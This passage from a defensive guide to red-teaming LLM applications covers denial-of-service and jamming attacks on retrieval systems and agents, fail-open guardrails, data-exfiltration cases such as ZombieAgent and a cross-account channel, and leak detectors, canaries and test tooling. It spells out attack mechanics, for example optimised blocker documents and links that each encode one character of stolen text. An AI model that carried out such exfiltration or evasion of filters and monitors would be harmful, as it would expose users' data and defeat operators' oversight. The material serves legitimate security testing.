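Three guardrail products failed to flag the attack. Another defence used a second model to remove irrelevant text from the retrieved documents. When the attack used a general-purpose puzzle, this filter lowered accuracy to zero while reasoning stayed at about six times its normal level, apparently because it kept the puzzle and discarded the useful text. Paraphrasing the documents worked better. It cut reasoning from 3,710 tokens to 250, and accuracy was 50 percent, compared with 60 percent without an attack. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tested largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing as a way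 to control costs.

### Documents that make a system refuse to answer

An attacker can also stop an assistant from answering one question while it answers all others normally. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document to the store the assistant searches. When someone asks the targeted question, the assistant retrieves the blocker along with genuine documents and replies that it lacks the information or cannot answer safely.

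A blocker document has two parts. The first is the question the attacker wants to block, which makes the search rank the document highly. The second is a string of 50 tokens that the attacker improves by trial and error. In each round, the attacker tries 32 random replacements for one token, asks the question each time, and keeps the version whose answer is most like a refusal. The attacker does not need to know which model or search system the company uses.

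In tests on six open models, the blockers stopped the system from answering between 28 and 73 percent of the questions it had previously answered. The search retrieved each blocker for its target question more than 97 percent of the time and never for another question. A simpler method, explicitly instructing the model to ignore everything else and refuse to answer, stopped between 5 and 90 percent.

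Blockers rarely worked on a model other than the one the attacker had practised on, with success rates between 0 and 19 percent. Practising on the real system would be conspicuous, because the search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions, and the attacker has to edit the document before each question. The attacker also has to know the exact wording of the targeted question, which is realistic mainly for standard forms and fixed reports.

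Still, an employee at the support company could have a motive to make the assistant refuse a request. Suppose a manager asks the assistant every month to summarise complaints about late deliveries, and the person responsible for deliveries can edit the document store. The manager might catch a false summary by checking it against the complaints, but a refusal contains no claims to check. A monitor that only tests whether the assistant is online would not detect the refusal.

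Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. One likely reason is that the benchmark rewards reluctance to give unsafe answers, and the attack exploits that reluctance. A company that makes its assistant refuse more often should therefore check how many legitimate questions it still answers.

### Loops of tool calls

A single reply has a maximum length, but an agent that uses tools can generate many replies before it finishes. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker runs a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server reports progress and requests another call that includes a long piece of text, then finally returns the correct result.

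Across six models and two benchmarks, the attack raised the average output to between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request. Between 76 and 96 percent of requests went through the long loop and still ended with a correct answer. The largest increase was 658-fold, for a model that normally generated 87 tokens. The model that generated the most text under attack had a smaller increase, about 95-fold, because it normally generated 950 tokens.

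The attack also slowed other users' work. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload on the same hardware, it ran at about half its normal speed. Monitors that look for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacks. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the resources the attack consumed, but it generally used everything the limits allowed.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack between a tool and a request, each of which looks harmless. The tool truthfully reports whether a background process, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The request asks the agent not to stop until it has confirmed that the process is complete. If new updates keep arriving, the agent keeps checking.

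Yu and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn, a comparison that tests of combined attacks need. The table shows the median number of tool calls made by one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which could take at most 40 turns.

| Condition | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Status tool available, original request | 4 |
| Request for confirmation, no status tool | 7 |
| Both, no new updates | 5 |
| Both, ten updates and then none | 37 |
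| Both, updates continue | 40 |
| Both, but the tool checks only the first version it saw | 22 |

Neither the tool nor the request had much effect alone, so separate reviews would probably approve both. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues gave them. The last row suggests a partial remedy, which is to have the tool check a fixed version of the data so that the agent can finish even while newer updates arrive.

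The measured increase in calls depends heavily on the study's turn limit. With a limit of 40 turns, the attacked agent made ten times the normal number of calls on this task. In another run with a limit of 200, it made 40 times the normal number. The agent stopped both times because it reached the limit, so these runs do not show how long it would have continued. The study's largest increase, nearly 94-fold, came from Claude Sonnet 5 on a different benchmark. Yu and colleagues simulated the background updates and selected the tasks, so these results are not typical. The attack requires a service that lets customers add tools, which the support assistant does not allow.

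### Long responses and leaked text at the same time

The clearest documented link between an availability problem and a leak comes from Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. Earlier work had found that endless repetition could make ChatGPT emit memorised training text, and OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token many times. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Dropbox researchers Breitenbach and Wood (2024) found that repeating a sequence of two tokens got past this filter.

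GPT-3.5 reproduced several sentences from a software tool's public documentation nearly word for word. GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. Neither text was confidential, but both results showed that the models could still output memorised text despite the filter.

Breitenbach and Wood also found that a very short request to repeat a phrase forever could keep GPT-4 generating text until the connection timed out after ten minutes. In one test, the model returned more than 10,700 tokens before the timeout. That was about a third of the maximum, so they estimate that the full response might have taken half an hour.

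The longest delays and the clearest leaks came from different requests, but one GPT-4 response both leaked text and caused a delay. It reproduced several Bible passages and then repeated a verse until it reached the maximum length. This was still a single attack with two consequences, because the delay did not help the attacker get the text. It is therefore useful for testers to record response times during extraction tests and to search unusually long responses for protected text.

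Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January 2024. By 29 January, OpenAI's filter blocked the longer repeated sequences, and its servers ended long-running requests with an error message. OpenAI confirmed the extraction of training data as a vulnerability but did not confirm the long delays as a bug.

### When a filter times out

In a true combination, the overload would make the leak possible. Suppose the support assistant sends each answer to a separate filter that looks for customers' names and addresses. The attacker floods the filter with long messages until it stops responding. The application must then either hold the answers back (failing closed) or send them unchecked (failing open).

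Commercial software can either block requests or let them through when a guardrail fails. Google Cloud documents a setting that bypasses a guardrail if the model behind it returns an error, though the default is to block. LiteLLM, which connects applications to models, documents a guardrail that either rejects a request when the guardrail is unreachable or lets the request through and logs a warning. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a developer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that filters often have less capacity than the main model and so fail first in heavy traffic. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements.

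*From Shield to Target* (2026) studies denial-of-service attacks on guardrails that use a language model to judge an agent's actions. If an overloaded guardrail fails open, an attacker could then steal customers' data, but this is an inference from how fail-open settings work, not a measured result.

Testers can examine the two steps separately. On an isolated copy, they switch the filter off and count how often a planted secret gets out. They then measure how often heavy traffic makes the filter time out. For an application that fails open, the chance of a leak under attack is roughly

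P(leak) = P(timeout) × P(leak without filter) + P(no timeout) × P(leak with filter)

In an invented example, the filter times out on 40 percent of answers, and the secret leaks 50 percent of the time without the filter and 2 percent of the time with it. The chance of a leak is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 21 percent, so the flood adds about 19 percentage points. The formula assumes that the filter times out as often on answers to the attacker's own messages as on other answers, so testers should also run the whole attack at least a few times.

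Failing closed prevents this leak but lets the attacker stop the service by overloading the filter. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, acknowledges this problem. It rejects ordinary actions when its checks fail but can still allow a few emergency actions, such as stopping the robot. The support assistant could similarly hold its replies for a member of staff while sending a fixed message to confirm that the complaint has arrived.

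### Noise as cover for a theft

Attackers sometimes flood an ordinary network with traffic to distract its staff from a theft. The same tactic might work against an AI assistant, but this is an inference from network security, not a measured result on AI systems.

Whether noise helps the attacker would depend on how the company monitors its assistant. Suppose staff can investigate 50 alerts a day and normally receive 40. If an attacker triggers 2,000 false alerts and the staff choose which ones to investigate at random, the chance that they investigate the one real theft falls from 100 percent to about 2.5 percent. The false alerts would not affect an automatic rule that blocks every email containing a contract number, provided the rule kept up with the traffic. The noise could also backfire by making the staff suspicious.

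To test this, testers can send the same canary out of an isolated copy of the system on a quiet day and during a flood, then compare how often and how quickly staff notice. They should keep the number of thefts the same in both tests, so that the flood is the only difference.

### Limits and measurements

A successful availability test can cause the damage it is meant to study, so testers have to set limits before it starts. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator in which tools could not take real actions, and Yu and colleagues used isolated environments with test data and fixed limits on each run. Kumar and colleagues tested commercial models, which they could not isolate, so they kept their samples small to avoid burdening the services.

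For the support assistant, testers should limit the tokens, tool calls and time for each request, in addition to capping spending on their API key. The limits on each request should match those of the live assistant, or the results will reflect the test's settings. Testers should also report how many runs hit a limit, because those runs could have used more resources without it. If an isolated copy of the application calls a rented model, it still adds load to a service that other customers use, so testers should send floods of requests to a stand-in for that model.

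| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Delay | The typical response time and the slowest few percent, for the attacker and for other customers |
| Tokens and tool calls | Text read, hidden reasoning and visible output, counted separately |
| Cost | The operator's cost per request, beside the normal cost and the attacker's own spending |
| Refusals | The share of legitimate requests that the assistant answered before the attack but not during it |
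| Correctness | Whether the answers are still right, since a correct answer can hide a costly attack |

Testers should take the same measurements with each proposed defence switched on and no attack under way. In the invented example at the start of this section, lowering the limit from 20 searches to 10 would reduce the cost of the worst email from about 58 cents to 19. Halving the searches saves two-thirds of the money because the assistant has more text to reread with each search. But if some genuine complaints need 12 searches, the new limit would stop the assistant from answering them even when nobody is attacking it.

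## How a test recognises a leak

People notice when an assistant slows down or refuses to answer, but an assistant that has just leaked a contract may seem to be working normally. An attack therefore finds a leak only if the test includes a leak detector that detects when protected data gets out. A poor detector can make a leaking system look safe.

Suppose the testers add a made-up contract to the support assistant's document store. One sentence in it reads "Northfield Dental pays $4,200 a month until June 2027, reference 83-40917-22615." The assistant could leak this by copying the whole sentence, or by copying it without the reference number. It could write that a dental practice pays a little over four thousand dollars a month on a deal that ends next summer. It could also give a harmless answer while emailing the contract to a stranger. Testers have several kinds of detector for these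 cases:

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Canary match | The text to check and a list of planted secrets | The secrets that appear in the text |
| Text overlap | The text to check and the protected documents | The length of the passages they share |
| Model as judge | The text to check and a description of what counts as a leak | A score or a verdict |
| Traffic and tool-call inspection | Everything the application sends out and every request to a tool | A record of which data would go where |
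| Data labels | Records marked with the people who may see them | An alarm when a marked record is about to reach someone else |

### Searching for planted canaries

The reference number in the contract is a canary. Software searches the assistant's output for it, which takes almost no computation. A match is strong evidence of a leak, and if every document has its own canary, it also shows which document leaked.

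A canary has to be long enough to make chance matches unlikely. Suppose the testers plant 100 canaries of six random digits each, and the assistant's answers contain 100,000 unrelated six-digit numbers. With a million possible values, the testers should expect about ten matches by chance. With twelve digits, as in the Northfield reference, they should expect practically none.

An exact search misses a canary if the model translates it, writes the digits as words or puts spaces between them. Testers can remove spaces and decode common formats before they search, but they won't anticipate every change. The search also misses any leak that doesn't include the canary, such as the sentence about the dental practice.

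*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark of data leaks by AI agents, tested several detectors on 1,000 passages of agent output. Canary matching caught 8 percent of the leaks and raised no false alarms. Adding a search for structured data, such as card numbers with valid check digits, raised the share to 18 percent. Most of the leaks probably involved data other than canaries, so these figures don't mean that canary matching overlooked canaries.

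El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models have learned to withhold obvious markers. If so, a canary that looks like a test marker could make an assistant seem safer than it is. A canary that looks like an ordinary reference number should give a fairer result.

### Measuring memorisation with exposure

Canaries can also show whether a model has memorised its fine-tuning data, but searching the model's answers may miss a secret that it has only partly memorised. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more sensitive measure called exposure. Testers add a sentence containing a random code to the training data and train the model. They then calculate the probability the model assigns to that sentence with each possible code, and rank the codes from most to least likely.

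Exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. If the canary ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 bits, because log₂(1) is zero. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

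| Rank of a six-digit canary | Exposure in bits | Chance that a canary never planted ranks at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 4.3 | 1 in 20 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the code being chosen at random. If the canary was not in the training data, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of an exposure of at least e bits is about 2^−e. This would not hold for a code such as 123456, which a model may rate as more likely because it is common in ordinary text. For the same reason, a language model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than four random words, even if neither was in its training data.

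In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. The canary ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet after the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, not 2, so a tester who only asked the model to finish the sentence could easily have missed the leak.

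They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Its model was trained on the messages of millions of users. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even those planted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, too little for their extraction method to recover them. But a translation model with 100,000 training examples fully memorised a canary that was planted four times. The support assistant's fine-tuning data are probably closer in size to the translation model's data.

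Exposure can also help the company choose its fine-tuning settings. In another of the paper's experiments, two models trained with different settings reached nearly the same accuracy, but one memorised its canary much more strongly. Testers should therefore use the settings planned for the real model. They should also plant some canaries once and others many times to see how repetition affects memorisation.

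Researchers still measure exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) searches a fine-tuned model's answers for canaries and also calculates each canary's exposure, because exposure can reveal slight memorisation even when no canary appears in the answers.

High exposure does not mean that a customer could extract the secret, because the ranking uses probabilities that the assistant does not show customers. The testers still have to check whether an attack can extract it.

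Ranking every possible secret is also slow, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample. If it ranks above all 1,000 codes in a sample, they can conclude only that its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sample, but the estimate can exceed the maximum possible exposure. That maximum depends on the canary's format. It is 13.3 bits for a four-digit code and higher for a six-digit one, so their exposures aren't directly comparable.

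### Copied passages and paraphrases

An overlap detector looks for runs of words that the assistant's output shares with a protected document. It can catch the Northfield sentence even if the reference number is missing. For a leak this short, it needs a much lower minimum than the 100 matching words that Ahmed and colleagues required for novels.

A limit of eight words can cause false alarms, because all the company's contracts may contain the same clause about late payment. The testers can remove passages that appear in several contracts or on the company's website, and count only text unique to one document. The detector would still miss the sentence about the dental practice, which reveals the customer's business, price and end date without copying more than a word or two in a row.

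To catch a paraphrase, testers can ask a second language model to judge whether the text reveals protected information. In *AgentLeak*, this made by far the largest difference:

| Detector | Leaks caught | False alarms on harmless passages |
|---|---|---|
| Canary match | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Canary match and structured data | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

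The last figure in the table is odd because, if any of the three detectors can raise an alarm, combining them cannot produce fewer false alarms than the judge alone. Elsewhere in the paper, El Yagoubi and colleagues give the judge's own false-alarm rate as 4.8 percent, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, the judge wrongly flagged about one harmless passage in 20.

They also report that 82 percent of the leaks they detected were paraphrases or similar disclosures, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnostic code. The counts behind that percentage add up to only 226 leaks, but more than 3,400 of the benchmark's runs leaked something, so the percentage must describe a small part of the data.

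The judge gives each passage a score, and the testers choose the score above which a passage counts as a leak. On a set of 200 passages labelled by hand, the judge missed 2.8 percent of leaks and flagged 12.4 percent of harmless passages at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.85, it missed 21.3 percent of leaks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues settled on 0.72, which was tuned on English text and may not suit other languages. Two teams could get quite different leak rates from the same answers by choosing different thresholds, so they should fix the threshold before the test and report it.

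The *AgentLeak* judge receives only the passage and a disguised label for the task, without the protected values, to avoid spreading sensitive data further. It therefore cannot tell a customer's real phone number from an invented one, but testers can compare its alarms with the original records afterwards. The judge also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so a hostile instruction in it could affect the verdict.

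### Inspecting outgoing traffic and tool calls

The detectors above would miss the emailed contract if testers applied them only to the assistant's answer. Testers also need to record every email, web request and file that leaves the application, along with the inputs to every tool. They can then search this material for protected data or check whether each destination is allowed. They will still miss leaks through routes that nobody thought to monitor, and a search of the contents can fail if the attack encodes the data or splits it up.

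EchoLeak showed that a web address can contain stolen data and that a trusted site may forward the data elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public. For any other address, it looks for a different site or asks the user. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, though the page may still be misleading or hostile.

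Such checks also stop harmless requests. In OpenAI's example, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London. The user probably wants the search site to know that, but an attacker could use a similar link to learn where someone lives. The check can detect that a link would send out personal data but not whether the user would mind, so ChatGPT asks the user to approve some links.

A safeguard may also be missing from one version of a product. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI introduced its first link checks in December 2023, but that its macOS and iOS apps lacked them. Testers should repeat each leak test in every app customers can use.

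### ZombieAgent and data sent in pieces

A detector that checks each request separately can miss data spread across many requests. In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hostile email made ChatGPT's research agent add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from changing the addresses it opened.

Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, then found a way around the new rule against changing links. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a hostile email containing ready-made links that each stood for a single character. ChatGPT opened these links unchanged, as the rule required, and the attacker could read the stolen text from the order of the visits. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their mailbox, without clicking anything.

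None of these requests would contain a complete canary, so searching each one for an exact match would find nothing. A detector that looks at a whole session has a better chance, because it can detect that ChatGPT read a mailbox and then visited the same unfamiliar site dozens of times. In a test, the most reliable evidence would be the records of the testers' own receiving server. The testers know which link stands for which character, so they can reassemble the text from those records and search it for the canary.

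Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its report on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a summary of press coverage, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links in emails unless the links met conditions such as appearing in a well-known public index. That resembles the rule OpenAI described later in January, although its post does not mention ZombieAgent. Testers should still examine whole sessions, because the order in which an agent visits public pages can also convey information.

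### Check Point's channel between accounts

Stolen data may also bypass the exits that a company monitors. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point found that one ChatGPT account could receive data from another through a service inside OpenAI's systems. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) dates their report to 8 September.

ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed-off environment with no direct access to the internet or to other users' containers. But all the containers fetched software packages from the same internal service and could attach notes to the items stored there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that a container in one account could read notes left by a container in another, and that Check Point split larger amounts of data into chunks.

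The attack needed an injection as its support attack. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver one: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a shared conversation, or a customised version of ChatGPT with a hidden instruction. In the demonstration, the victim then sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also fetched a hidden task from the shared service, read the victim's Gmail and left the results where the attacker's account could retrieve them.

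A search of the answer would have found nothing, and a monitor on internet connections would not have recorded the transfer between accounts. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) mentions one visible sign, a small label showing that ChatGPT had contacted Gmail, but it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to stop it. A log of tool calls would give testers the same clue by showing that ChatGPT had opened the mailbox when the user's question did not require it.

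Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report. Check Point had already found a different hidden route in the same product that year, and it warned that other platforms might have similar flaws.

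Testers of the support assistant can look for this kind of leak by putting a canary in one customer's account and searching for it from another. The search should cover caches, package stores and any other service that both accounts can reach, even if the service is unrelated to customer data.

### Tracking labelled data

Developers can also mark data at the source and have the application track it, a technique called taint tracking. When the assistant retrieves the Northfield contract, the application attaches a label listing who may see it. The label stays with every copy, and before an email goes out, the application checks whether the label lists the recipient. CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from outside text, makes a similar check before each action.

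The check does not depend on wording, so paraphrasing or translating the contract does not get around it. It could also catch an attack like ZombieAgent, provided the label covers the model's choice of links as well as the text it writes.

Once a language model has read both a confidential contract and a public help page, the application cannot tell which of them a particular sentence in the model's output came from. The cautious rule is to give the contract's confidentiality label to everything the model writes afterwards, but then a reply about opening hours from the help page sets off an alarm. Developers can reduce these false alarms by having the model handle each document in a separate request.

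Labels do not help detect leaks of data that was never labelled, such as a complaint that the model memorised during fine-tuning. Data also loses its label if it passes through a part of the system that does not support labels. For example, data written to a shared service such as the one Check Point found would lose its label unless OpenAI had also built label tracking into that service.

### False alarms and control canaries

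A pattern search will flag any phone number in the right format, even one the support assistant invented. It can also flag unrelated numbers, such as a support ticket in *AgentLeak* whose digits had the layout of a US Social Security number. Comparing the output with the real records removes most of these false alarms, though an invented number can occasionally match a real one.

A test can mistake public text for a leak if the assistant repeats something from the company's website that also appears in a confidential document. Testers can search public sources for the matching passage, but failing to find it with a search engine does not prove that it was secret.

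Data that the user was entitled to see is harder to rule out, since the text is both genuine and confidential. If Northfield asks about its own contract, the same sentence is a correct answer. The detector therefore needs information about who is asking and what that person may see. For *AgentLeak*, two specialists in each field decided which data a task required. They agreed substantially but not completely, so some cases remain doubtful even after careful human judgement.

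Testers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate with control canaries, which are secrets kept out of the system. For example, they might create 400 secrets in the same format, plant 200 chosen at random and keep the other 200 as controls. They then run the same requests and the same detector for both groups. Suppose the detector counts near matches and reports 12 planted canaries and 3 controls. The 3 control reports must be false, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent, so about 3 of the 12 apparent leaks are probably false too.

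If the detector flags none of the 200 controls, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers must never type a control canary into a prompt, because the model could repeat it.

Controls are also useful for exposure. A canary that was never planted reaches an exposure of 10 bits only about once in 1,000 times, but among 100 such canaries the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent. If the planted canaries score no higher as a group than the controls, one high value is weak evidence of memorisation.

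When a model judges whether the assistant leaked the contract, the testers can repeat the whole attack on a copy of the system from which they have removed the contract. If the model reports that this copy leaked the contract, the report is a false alarm.

False alarms matter more when leaks are rare. The accuracy figures for the *AgentLeak* detectors imply that about half of the test passages contained a leak. If only 100 of 10,000 passages did, the three detectors together would flag about 93 of the leaks, but also about 475 harmless passages. Someone would have to check all of these roughly 570 alarms, and about five out of six would be false.

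### What final answers leave out

The *AgentLeak* results show that the leaks a test finds depend heavily on where testers look. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 pieces of sensitive information, of which the agent needed three. Five models each attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent. The researchers counted a leak whenever a piece of information the task did not require appeared where they were checking.

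The table shows the percentage of runs with a leak when two agents worked together. The last column counts the runs in which the final answer contained no leak but the agents' messages or shared memory did.

| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents | Clean answer, internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
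| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 | 48.7 |
| All 4,979 runs | 27.2 | 68.8 | 41.7 |

A tester who read only the final answers would have found leaks in 27.2 percent of the runs. Including messages and shared memory raises the figure to 68.9 percent. The difference of 41.7 percentage points is a share of all runs, although the abstract describes it as the share of violations missed by checking only final answers. About 60 percent of the runs that leaked had no leak in the final answer.

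Reading only final answers would also have made the pair of agents look safer than the single agent, which leaked in 43.2 percent of its final answers. The pair no longer looks safer once one reads the messages between its two agents.

The researchers checked tool inputs in a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model. Depending on the model, agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86 percent of tasks. Most people would be more likely to call this a leak than a message between two agents, because another company may run the tool, while the message may never leave the company. El Yagoubi and colleagues count such messages because unnecessary copies give attackers and careless staff more chances to expose the data. Their 68.9 percent is therefore not a rate of successful theft. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

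Detector errors affect these figures too. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but it also raises false alarms. A rough correction is

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of leaks caught − false-alarm rate)

If the error rates from the test passages also applied to whole runs, the true leak rate would be about 25 percent for final answers, slightly lower than reported, and 72 percent for messages between agents, slightly higher than reported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported rate of 3.3 percent for final answers is below the detector's 4.8 percent false-alarm rate, so possibly none of those leaks were real.

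The benchmark is better evidence of how often agents leak data in ordinary use than of how well attacks work. El Yagoubi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.9 percent, but they counted an attack as successful if any sensitive data leaked anywhere during the run, whether or not the attack caused it. Messages between agents leaked sensitive data in 69.3 percent of runs without an attack, 70.6 percent with a weak attacker and 66.3 percent with a strong one. These figures suggest that the attacks added little or nothing to the leaks in those messages.

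Where testers look for leaks also affects which defence seems to work. In a separate set of tasks without attacks, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48 to 1 percent but left leaks in messages and memory at 31 percent. The researchers then built a filter for messages and memory. In 120 trial tasks, it cut leaks there from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because the agents sometimes needed the data that the filter had removed.

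## Running the tests and reading the results

A leak detector can show that an attack worked once. To learn how often it works, testers have to repeat it many times, so they usually automate the test.

### The parts of an automated test

In a test of the contract theft, an attack generator writes a hostile email, and a connection to the target delivers it to the test copy's inbox. The leak detector searches the testers' outside mailbox for the canary from the contract. A log stores the email, the assistant's reply and tool calls, the versions and settings in use, and the detector's result. The testers then restore the system to its starting state and run the test again.

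Two free tools supply most of these parts. *garak* comes from the chip company Nvidia, and *garak* (2024), the paper that describes it, compares it to a network scanner, which sends packets to a system and analyses the responses. Microsoft develops PyRIT, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The tools use different names for similar parts:

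| Part of the test | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Probe, sometimes with a "buff" that alters its prompts | Prompt datasets, converters and automated attack strategies |
| Connection to the target | Generator | Target |
| Leak detector | Detector | Scorer |

In garak, "generator" means the system that generates the answers, not the part that generates the attacks.

garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls each unique try at breaking the target an attempt. According to garak's command reference, the tester can choose how many answers to collect for each prompt and how high a detector's score must be to count as a hit. garak's *Reporting* describes a full report of the run, a summary, and a separate log of the successful attempts. The full report also marks attempts that never reached the target. Testers should leave those out of the success rate. If 20 of 100 emails never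 arrive and 8 of the rest cause a leak, the rate is 10 percent, not 8.

In an example from garak's *reading the results*, 17 of 20 outputs were acceptable, which the tool reports as a failure rate of 15 percent. This rate counts the target's failures, so a high rate means the attack worked well. With only 20 outputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 3 to 38 percent.

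garak can also calculate such ranges by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the rate varies between them. Plain bootstrapping doesn't work when there are no hits, because every sample then gives a rate of zero.

PyRIT is the clearer choice for attacks with several linked messages, because some of its strategies continue over several turns of a conversation. garak has both fixed and adaptive probes, so it is not limited to prepared prompts. The contract theft, however, enters through an email, passes through the document search and leaves through the mail tool. To run it with either tool, the testers would probably have to write their own connection that delivers the email and returns whatever arrives in the outside mailbox. Otherwise the detector would examine only the assistant's reply.

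### What people add

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from these operations. They recommend starting with the damage an attacker could do and working backwards, much as one builds an attack tree. They also found that simple attacks often work as well as attacks that need a model's weights and heavy computation, especially when testers combine several techniques against the whole application.

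One operation extracted private user data in three steps. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions the application had. A second injection, hidden in outside content, then made the model write a program that called those functions. Running the program sent the data out. The testers wrote the injections by hand, and each step depended on what they had learned about the system.

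In another case, an outdated component in a video-processing application let a malicious video file trigger server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw as in the TicketOracle test. A tool that only sends prompts to the model would have missed it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues value automation because it covers more attacks and repeats them often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. They still want people to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise kinds of harm that no existing test measures. A language model can judge simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but they found it less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, so they turned to specialists for those. They also want people to judge how an answer would affect someone in distress, or what it would mean in another culture.

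This is Microsoft's account of its own work. It gives good examples of what people contribute but doesn't show how much, because it doesn't include a count of the flaws that people found and the tools missed. For the support assistant, a sensible division of work would be for people to find a chain that works once and for software to repeat it with variations.

### From single steps to a chain

Suppose the testers send 100 hostile emails to the support assistant, with these invented results:

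| Step | Emails that got this far | Chance of success, given the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the planted instruction | 60 of 100 | 0.6 |
| The search returns another customer's contract | 30 of 60 | 0.5 |
| The contract reaches the outside mailbox | 12 of 30 | 0.4 |

The success rate of the whole chain is the product of the three chances:

P(leak) = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Each chance after the first is conditional, meaning it applies only to emails that passed the earlier steps. Testers can't replace these figures with results from separate tests. For example, the earlier check used a customer's login instead of the staff account, so it would put a zero in the second row.

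An attacker can also try more than once. If every email has a 12 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 emails is

1 − (1 − 0.12)^20 ≈ 0.92

The 12 percent estimate is uncertain because 12 leaks in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 6 and 20 percent. The chance of a leak in 20 emails could therefore be from about 73 to 99 percent. The estimate for the last step is even less certain because only 30 emails got that far. The testers can measure it better by starting at that step, giving the model both the instruction and the contract, and counting how often the contract leaks.

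A result of zero leaks also leaves room for doubt. To find the highest rate that 100 failures leave plausible, testers look for the rate p at which a run of 100 failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. At a true rate of 3 percent, an attacker who sent another 100 emails would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

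### Why attempts are seldom independent

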